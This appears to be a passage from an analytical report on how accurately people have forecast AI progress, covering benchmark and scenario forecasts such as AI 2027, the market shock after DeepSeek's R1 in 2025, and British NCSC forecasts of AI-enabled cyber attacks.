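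Some of the results favour the forecasters. Wrong forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so forecasters did not generally treat technologies as more distant than they were. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, for reasons not found in the data. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, and panels of experts were best at predicting whether it would happen.

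Carie Mullins, who worked on that study, then extended the method for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 761 forecasts, all at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents dated between 1964 and 2000, including *The Limits to Growth* and several United Nations projections. Her team could establish the outcomes of 435 forecasts, and analysed 423 after removing outliers.

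About 36 per cent of the forecasts succeeded under the same 30 per cent rule. The success rate was 37 per cent for technology, 41 for population and 18 for the economy. Mullins calculated that picking dates at random would have succeeded 21 per cent of the time. Forecasts of more than 20 years did as well as ten-year forecasts, but the rule gives longer forecasts more room for error, with an 18-year window for a 30-year forecast and a six-year window for a ten-year one.

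Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 49 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for forecasts based on experts' judgement. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one RAND report of 1964, so the gap may reflect the quality of that report more than the ability of experts in general. The report predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka, a weapon of this kind, dates from 1942. The results also don't reproduce Fye's finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. Only 19 of the 58 events that experts predicted had happened, compared with 52 of the 78 predicted from numerical trends.

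Mullins's test doesn't establish her further claim that every method beats a random guess. She assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for evidence against that assumption. The experts' 17 per cent was below the 21 per cent for guessing, but not far enough below to count as such evidence. The finding that early and late errors balance has a similar weakness, because an error in years can be calculated only for events that happened. The calculation leaves out the other 187 forecasts, many of which must have been too optimistic.

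In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser, who had commissioned Mullins, looked for other collections of scored long-range forecasts. He found a few, including those by Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti, and thought they all shared many of the same limitations. For example, old forecasts seldom include probabilities, so a scorer can't tell how confident the forecaster was.

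### The record on AI

Forecasts of AI are easier to score because, since about 2021, organisers have asked for numerical predictions and decided in advance how to judge them. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions.

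In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts and others superforecasters, who have a proven record in earlier contests. Since 2025 it has also surveyed a standing panel of both groups. The website AI Digest collected predictions about 2025 from 421 volunteers, mostly junior people in AI, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares those predictions with what happened.

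Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote down in 2021 what he expected over the next five years. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, checks these predictions and gives a highly favourable verdict, though its author also worked on Kokotajlo's later scenario, AI 2027. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, anyone can predict when "weakly general" AI will arrive.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Direction of error |
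|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH of 13% by June 2022 (Steinhardt's forecasters) | 2021 | 50% | Too slow |
| AI beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 (Kokotajlo) | 2021 | Late 2022 | Too slow |
| A rise in AI-generated propaganda (Kokotajlo) | 2021 | Did not arrive | Too fast |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 2.3% likely (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | 2022 | Gold-level score in July 2025 | Too slow |
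| AI smarter than any single person in 2025 (Elon Musk) | 2024 | Mostly false | Too fast |
| 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by end of 2025 (AI Digest) | Around the start of 2025 | 41% | None |
| 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking-contest tasks, by end of 2025 (AI Digest) | Around the start of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by end of 2025 (AI Digest) | Around the start of 2025 | 81% | Too fast |
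| Annualised revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together (AI Digest) | Around the start of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| 2% of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem (AI Digest) | Around the start of 2025 | 0.6% | Too fast |
| Events of 2025 in the AI 2027 scenario | April 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Too fast |
| 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, by end of 2030 (the Institute's experts) | 2025 | 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed | Too slow |
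| Weakly general AI in about 2027 (Metaculus) | 2025 | By July 2026 the date was August 2028 | Too fast so far |

The largest error in forecasting a test score is also the oldest. In August 2021 the best model solved about 7 per cent of the MATH problems, and Steinhardt's forecasters expected a score of about 50 per cent in 2025. Google's Minerva reached that score in June 2022. Google had further trained a very large language model on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it work step by step, and taken the most common of its many answers. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted this result. But the same forecasters slightly overestimated progress on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures.

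The people in the 2022 tournament did little better on AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four AI questions, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts 24.6 per cent. But both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

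Superforecasters and experts did about equally well across all 38 questions that came due by mid-2025. As individuals, neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or one that assumed no change. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat trend extension.

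The volunteers who forecast 2025 were much closer on test scores, perhaps because they had seen the earlier surprises. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they predicted a score of 1.1, where 1 matches a human expert, and the actual score was 1.13. Their largest error on a test was on Cybench, which measures hacking ability. Based on the reasons they gave, Epoch AI suspects that some did not extend the existing trend and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

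Their overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may be partly due to flaws in the test. Epoch AI doubted this, citing estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of the test's problems were faulty. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved every sound problem and none of these would score about 84 per cent, so a score of 81 per cent was close to the most that anyone could have expected.

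The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has been more cautious than the volunteers. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent at the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one quarter's problems. Later sets of problems may be harder, but the Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

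*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median forecast in the panel's first survey was a 60 per cent chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, six of them unsolved at the time, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the problems, based on work by a model it had not released. If mathematicians agree that the work settles the problem, the 60 per cent forecast will look very low.

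In the panel's fifth survey, in February 2026, the Institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting test. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the Institute's summary made superforecasters sound more bullish than they were. By July, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

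That means the test did not detect a difference between them, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. Metaculus ran its own contest in the spring, on questions such as the average American petrol price in April, and kept the professionals' forecasts hidden from the programs. The professionals still won, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026).

### Forecasts that ran too fast

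Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research at an imaginary company, OpenBrain, and rapidly becomes superhuman in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate how fast events moved compared with the scenario.

OpenAI, for example, was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace. Combining their measures, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that overall progress ran at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

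The 65 per cent depends on choices the two of them made. They averaged the numerical predictions by category because seven of the 15 concern computing power. Averaging all 15 separately gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. One result also depends on which version of their forecast is used. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. The 80 per cent horizon for coding moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from their forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

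Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but prove unreliable in practice. They admit that some were easy, including one that was already true when they published. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals but now put the gap at zero to two months, a considerable error for anyone planning around who will have a capability first.

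Revenue and valuation are the main exceptions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. One of the graders wrote in a later reply on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since pulled further ahead and that valuation was about on track. In the scenario, the leading company has revenue of $55 billion a year in 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

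If AI progress continued at 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, the scenario's explosive phase would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo put it later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow. A pace measured over nine months is weak evidence for dates that far off. The scenario was also never the group's agreed best guess. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. When Lifland graded the scenario, his own median for full automation of coding was the early 2030s, and Kokotajlo's had moved to 2029.

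The Metaculus date slipped at least partly for a different reason. The forecasters' median for weakly general AI moved from around 2027 in 2025 to 23 August 2028 as of 26 July 2026, during a year of fast progress. The question requires one system to pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, do well on an American school mathematics exam from images of the questions, and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, within about 100 hours of play.

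A frontier model could probably pass some of the four tests easily, but nobody has much reason to put one system through all of them, and the Loebner Prize has stopped running. Part of the delay probably reflects how long forecasters expect it to take for someone to hold the test. A minister who saw only the forecast date would reasonably, and perhaps wrongly, take it as evidence that AI progress had slowed.

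Individuals made bolder claims. *2025 in AI predictions* judges them one by one, including Musk's forecast and Aidan McLau's estimate of a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, the same odds the expert panel gave for 2040. No OpenAI model solved one in 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that AI would prove theorems as well as he could by the end of that year, a claim also judged "false".

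One forecast of fast AI progress has fared better. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AI as capable as people across the board by 2027. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as still open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong. The wrong one was that models anyone can download would fade.

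### Narrow scores and broad effects

Forecasts that underestimated the speed of progress mostly concern scores on fixed tests, while those that overestimated it mostly concern a system doing everything a person can, or outcomes that depend on many other people, such as public opinion or propaganda. Companies know what a test requires and can train for it. Changing how the public votes or how an office works takes longer, and nobody is in charge of it.

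Revenue does not fit this division. It depends on millions of customers, yet the volunteers underestimated it by half. Their outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion explains only part of the error. Epoch AI calculates that if they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed it would triple, they would have forecast $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

The direction of error also depends on who is forecasting. The superforecasters of 2022 doubted that AI would advance quickly and underestimated its progress. Half of the AI Digest volunteers expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and the group overestimated how worried the public would be. In this record, forecasters who distrusted the trend in AI underestimated it, while enthusiasts tended to assume that the rest of the world would keep up with it, so the record is not evidence that test scores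 always beat forecasts.

The 2022 tournament suggests that forecasting errors also differ between software and physical industries. The same superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress in AI and overestimated it in hydrogen and carbon capture, which need factories and cheap energy. Kott and Perconti's gap between information and physical technology is consistent with this, and it would make AI easier to underestimate while it is software than when it has to work through robots or power stations.

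### Right about the measure, wrong about the consequence

The time horizon for coding kept to a typical path from the model used for AI 2027, but AI's speed-up of AI research was well behind the forecast. The group behind AI 2027 had to lower its estimate of the speed-up even for early 2025. In a randomised trial, METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

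In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median response was that AI doubled coding speed, but this does not double the speed of research. If coding takes 40 per cent of the time on a project and everything else, including experiments, takes 60, then halving the coding time cuts the total to 20 + 60 = 80 per cent of what it was, which makes the project 1.25 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would make it only 1.67 times as fast unless the rest also sped up.

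Tests also leave out much of what makes work difficult. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many experiments at once. A score above a human expert's therefore did not mean that companies could hand their research over to AI at the end of 2025. The effect on research can still come later. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

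Forecasts can also be too low. The AI Digest volunteers gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025. Many argued that a model was unlikely to devise a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. But a model also qualified for the high rating if it could give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Forecasters had overlooked this more ordinary ability, which was enough for OpenAI to raise the rating and change its safeguards.

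Some forecasts are hard to check because the organisations that run the measures change them. The volunteers gave a 40 per cent chance that OpenAI would also raise its rating for persuasion, but the company removed that category in April 2025, so the question had no answer. The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was for a faulty test. Epoch AI, which runs it, published a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

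Kott and Perconti checked whether a forecast weapon existed and deliberately ignored whether it mattered, because a weapon's effect depends on whether a war happens and who fights it. This is a sensible way to score technology forecasts, but it leaves out most of what a defence ministry wants to know.

People who agree about next year's scores can disagree about what those scores mean. Among the AI Digest volunteers, those who expected very powerful AI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate on 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined forecasts about dangers such as AI and pandemics, and found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on 38 questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. A government therefore can't decide whose forecasts for 2040 to believe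 by checking who was right about last year.

Long-range forecasts of general AI do not agree either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it comes this century. Metaculus forecasters, who use a different definition, expect the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The Institute's question also depends on when most of its panellists will agree that general AI exists, so forecasters have to predict the other panellists' opinions as well as the technology.

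The answers to the next questions from the 2022 tournament are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts put it at 9 per cent.

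## Who was surprised by DeepSeek in 2025, and why?

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell by nearly 17 per cent on 27 January as investors worried that cheap models would reduce demand for those chips. Forbes called this the largest one-day loss in market value by any company in history, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

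### What was public before the crash

DeepSeek had published its methods throughout 2024, including two that made its later models cheap. One, called "mixture of experts", builds a model from many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The other compresses the data a model stores about the text so far. In November DeepSeek let the public try a preview of R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September with o1-preview.

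At the end of December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek claimed that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave the training cost that newspapers quoted a month later. It also mentioned that DeepSeek had used a model from the "R1 series" to improve V3's reasoning, so anyone who read the report at New Year could learn that R1 existed.

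Specialists had been watching DeepSeek with admiration for most of a year, according to *The real DeepSeek revelation* (Albergotti, 2025). More than two weeks before the crash, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told Albergotti that DeepSeek's success was the industry's "Sputnik moment". DeepSeek had not yet released R1.

The phrase "Sputnik moment" spread after the investor Marc Andreessen used it in a post about R1 on 26 January. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's free app had by then reached the top of the App Store. The next day US stocks lost over $1 trillion, and President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries". Meyer (2025) wrote that the administration "appears to have been blindsided". This was a journalist's impression, and Trump's officials had been in their jobs for a week at most, since he took office on the day DeepSeek released R1.

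The Sputnik comparison fits the reaction to R1, since in both cases specialists were much less surprised than the public. It fits the achievement less well, because the Soviet Union reached orbit first, while R1 repeated something OpenAI had done four months earlier. The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 is a closer match, since there too a rival reproduced an American achievement sooner than most officials expected.

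### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American export controls. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek estimated would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments.

The figure is therefore the price of one successful run at rental rates. Buying the chips would have cost far more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the cost of 50,000 chips of that generation at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost about $41 million.

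The $5.6 million also excluded the cost of training R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first made a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards correct answers. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the engineers therefore began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, trained on further examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning to make the model helpful. When Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of this stage at $294,000.

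Commentators often compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend on everything they do. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written days after the crash, put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost five to nine times as much to train as V3. That is an impressive saving, but far smaller than the hundredfold one some people imagined.

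### Why officials missed it

Langan Riekhof and Lin give two reasons for the shock. The first is that papers, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened, but government officials did not talk often enough with the researchers who were following it. The dates above support the claim that the evidence was public. The claim that most researchers were not shocked is harder to check, because Langan Riekhof and Lin cite comments by Stanford academics that came out more than two weeks after the crash, when hindsight could have affected them. Albergotti's conversation with Lehane is better evidence because it took place earlier, though it concerns only one person.

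Poor contact between officials and scientists also can't explain investors' behaviour. They had plenty of money to hire experts, and V3's cost had been public for a month when Nvidia's shares collapsed. The main change in January was that millions of people could try a free app, and this demonstration seems to have persuaded people whom a technical report had not. Amodei suspects R1 drew so much attention partly because it was the first model to show users its reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 kept hidden.

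The second reason is that many observers assumed Chinese companies could not make competitive models without the best American AI chips, whose sale to China the United States had restricted since 2022. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, this was a failure of imagination. DeepSeek's engineers tailored their software to the hardware they had, a decades-old technique that had fallen out of favour as computing power grew cheaper. For example, they did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones, and they arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data travelled between them. American observers may also have been mirror-imaging, expecting Chinese engineers to respond to a shortage as an American company with plenty of chips would.

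### Was DeepSeek simply on trend?

Amodei thought that V3 was roughly what anyone following the industry's costs should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so a model as good as Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper to train. V3 was also somewhat worse than Sonnet, a gap he thought equivalent to halving the training budget. By these estimates, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train as Sonnet, without any unusual breakthrough.

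By that estimate, V3's cost of $5.6 million was on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million, and behind the trend if Sonnet cost less. Amodei, who knew Sonnet's actual cost, called V3's cost "on-trend at best".

The result depends heavily on Amodei's guess of a fourfold improvement each year. In 2020 his team had estimated that better algorithms alone gave a 1.68-fold improvement each year. At that rate, V3 should have been only about three times cheaper than Sonnet, and DeepSeek would have been well ahead of the trend. But the lower rate leaves out better hardware, and Amodei thought that progress had sped up since 2020. Prices support his view, since Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, scored higher on almost every test and cost users about a tenth as much, a fall of more than sixfold a year.

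Amodei also had interests at stake, since he runs one of DeepSeek's competitors and his essay argues for tighter export controls. One reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, which the people behind the ARC-AGI test considered much more important than R1. If American laboratories did not already know how far reinforcement learning could go without human examples, then DeepSeek taught researchers something too. Still, Amodei agreed that it was new and geopolitically important that the first company to show the expected fall in costs, with V3, was Chinese.

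This is compatible with Langan Riekhof and Lin's first point, since a trend that specialists follow can easily surprise a minister who does not. The disagreement is about chips. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, perhaps a third to a half as many as the main American companies. He concludes that the company was not seriously short of chips and that export controls were not the main cause of its innovations. If the number is right, DeepSeek's success is little evidence about whether software can make up for a shortage. If DeepSeek had only a few thousand chips, Langan Riekhof and Lin are right. The V3 report does not settle how many it had, because it covers only the 2,048 chips in the training cluster.

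### What later tests found

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

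CAISI also challenged DeepSeek's reputation for cheapness, finding that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average to reach a similar level of performance. That was the cost of using a model, whereas the argument in January had been about the cost of training one. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had still grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January, presumably in part because people could run them on their own computers and pay only for the hardware.

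DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April 2026. Several groups have since estimated how far it and similar models trail the best American ones.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | DeepSeek V3 and American models | 7 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
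| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |

Epoch AI bases its figure on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index, but covers open-weight models from any country over a shorter period. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by three months.

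CAISI may have found a longer lag for V4 because it used some tests that DeepSeek could not have trained for. Its nine benchmarks included two sets of unpublished problems, one of abstract puzzles and one of software tasks that CAISI wrote itself. DeepSeek's own estimate of V4's lag is the lowest, and the company has a reason to make the gap look small.

A lag of months can look tiny when expressed as a difference in scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart. The four-month gap that Edwards and Emberson found was 8 points on an index where GPT-5 scores 150, or about 5 per cent, so a 2.7 per cent gap on another scale could easily mean a lag of some months. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant.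 If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a model eight months behind always manages tasks a quarter as long, so the absolute difference in task length keeps growing.

### Overestimating China

The reaction to R1 was partly a false alarm. DeepSeek's progress was real and its cost figure was accurate as far as it went, but China had not caught up, and Nvidia's shares reached a new record by late June 2025. Siegler (2026), in *DeepSought*, looked back on the episode as "more of a hiccup". The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, came to a similar view when V4 appeared. Its *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* recalls the alarm R1 raised about China catching up, but finds no evidence in V4 that Chinese companies are closing the gap and suggests it may even be widening.

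Some Western observers went from underestimating DeepSeek to overestimating it within about a month. The same argument returned in July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to Moonshot's own results on benchmarks it chose. On the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 scored 44 in September, while the best American models had 53 or more.

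Interested parties push estimates of DeepSeek's lag in both directions. OpenAI benefits if politicians see a Chinese threat and support American AI companies. But when CAISI published its tests, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A lag of seven or eight months fits neither description well.

### Judging a foreign laboratory from outside

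A laboratory that wants to show off its engineering, as DeepSeek did, can reveal a lot in its papers, but outsiders can confirm only part of it. Amodei notes that anyone can verify the size of V3 by downloading it, but not the amount of text that DeepSeek trained it on. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 chip-hours per trillion, which gives the 2.664 million chip-hours it claimed for the main training stage. These numbers are consistent with each other, but if the token count were false, the cost would be false too.

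Reported chip counts are less reliable than they look. Amodei said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, Nvidia's more powerful chip, but later corrected this to a mixture of H100s, H800s and weaker H20s. H800s were legal to sell to China until October 2023, and H20s were still legal when he made the correction, but any H100s must have been smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with export controls, but a US House committee later concluded that DeepSeek had relied partly on restricted chips.

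Even a correct count of a rival's chips goes out of date as a measure of what the rival can do. If the computing needed for a given task falls fourfold a year, 50,000 chips can do next year what would take 200,000 today. An analyst who judged a rival by its chips alone could repeat the mistake of the CIA analysts who judged the Soviet bomb project by its uranium.

Energy use can reveal very large projects but is a poor way to spot small ones. An H800 draws up to about 700 watts, and servers and cooling roughly double that, so the cluster that trained V3 needed about 3 megawatts, no more than many factories use. A million such chips would need about 1.4 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a country can hardly hide that much power use. Amodei similarly argues that a company can hide $1 billion of chip purchases, but hardly $100 billion.

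Released models are the best evidence, since anyone can test them as CAISI did, but they show only the minimum that a laboratory can do. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, quotes Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec pointing out that China also runs models it has not released, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than it appears. It could be larger because American companies hold models back too, as OpenAI did with the one behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Comparing released models measures the difference in what companies choose to publish, and a change in those choices could look like a change in ability.

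CAISI already has orders to assess foreign AI, but it can't evaluate a model it doesn't have, so finding out about unreleased models takes people as well as tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that if the US government ever took over the development of general AI, it should set up a division to track rivals' progress and plan for a rival developing it first or stealing an American model.

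The size of the gap may matter less to armies than how each side uses the AI it has. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months means little in war because armed forces need years to integrate AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official it interviewed, thinks that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever puts them into service faster. An estimate based on benchmarks would miss this difference in speed, just as Israel's knowledge of the Sagger did not reveal how the Egyptians would use it.

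## Did AI hacking ability outrun official forecasts?

Few officials had written down what they expected of DeepSeek, so it is hard to say how wrong they were. Official expectations about AI and hacking are better documented. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of Britain's intelligence agency GCHQ that protects the country's networks, published forecasts in January 2024 and May 2025, using terms for likelihood that the government defines numerically. Its analysts draw on classified intelligence as well as public research.

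### Two British forecasts

The first forecast, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered the two years from January 2024. The analysts were almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, mostly by improving familiar methods such as fraudulent emails. They thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. They assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" and advised keeping that assumption under review.

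The NCSC also rated how much AI would help at each stage of an attack. An intruder who has reached one computer usually has to move through the network to others, a step called lateral movement. The NCSC expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help with this, and novices none. It thought sophisticated uses required good training data, and that perhaps only the most capable states had collected enough malware to train a model.

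That reasoning applies to attackers who build their own AI systems, but the hacking ability that later alarmed governments came from general-purpose models that AI companies were training at their own expense. The analysts had partly allowed for this. They saw a "realistic possibility" (a little under even odds) that expertise and data would matter less as better models spread.

Their assumption about breakthroughs was less useful because they defined transformative AI as a system that transforms society, and nothing of that kind arrived in 2024. The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced that September were a more modest advance and didn't obviously warrant a review.

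The second forecast, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out on 7 May 2025. The NCSC now expected AI to matter most in finding and exploiting software flaws. But it called "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely up to 2027 and said skilled people would need to stay involved. It also wrote in the introduction that "technical surprise is likely."

Neither judgement is among the six key judgements at the front. A minister who read only that page would have learned that AI was making attacks more effective, but would have missed the forecast about automation and the warning that events might prove it wrong.

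### What "unlikely" meant

British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale of words, the probability yardstick, so that readers don't have to guess the odds as Sherman Kent's readers did in 1951. The government describes the scale in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| Term | Approximate probability | A forecast of May 2025 that used the term |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
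| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% | None |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% | Fully automated advanced attacks |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
| Likely | 55% to 75% | Technical surprise |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% | AI increases intrusions by improving existing methods, without creating new ones |
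| Almost certain | 95% or more | More frequent and more intense cyber threats |

On this scale, "unlikely" meant that the NCSC gave fully automated attacks a chance of between one in four and about one in three. Fermi's ten per cent, which Rabi refused to call remote, would count as "highly unlikely", one band lower. A hospital manager would have misread the NCSC if she had taken "unlikely" to mean that she could ignore the matter until 2028, as many people would in conversation.

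Under the same guidance, analysts should rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, separately from the probability. The rating depends partly on how quickly the subject is changing. Two forecasts of 30 per cent can therefore warrant very different levels of confidence, because one may rest on decades of data and the other on a few months of it. The NCSC published no confidence rating with its May 2025 forecast, and the closest it came was the sentence about technical surprise.

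### The campaign of November 2025

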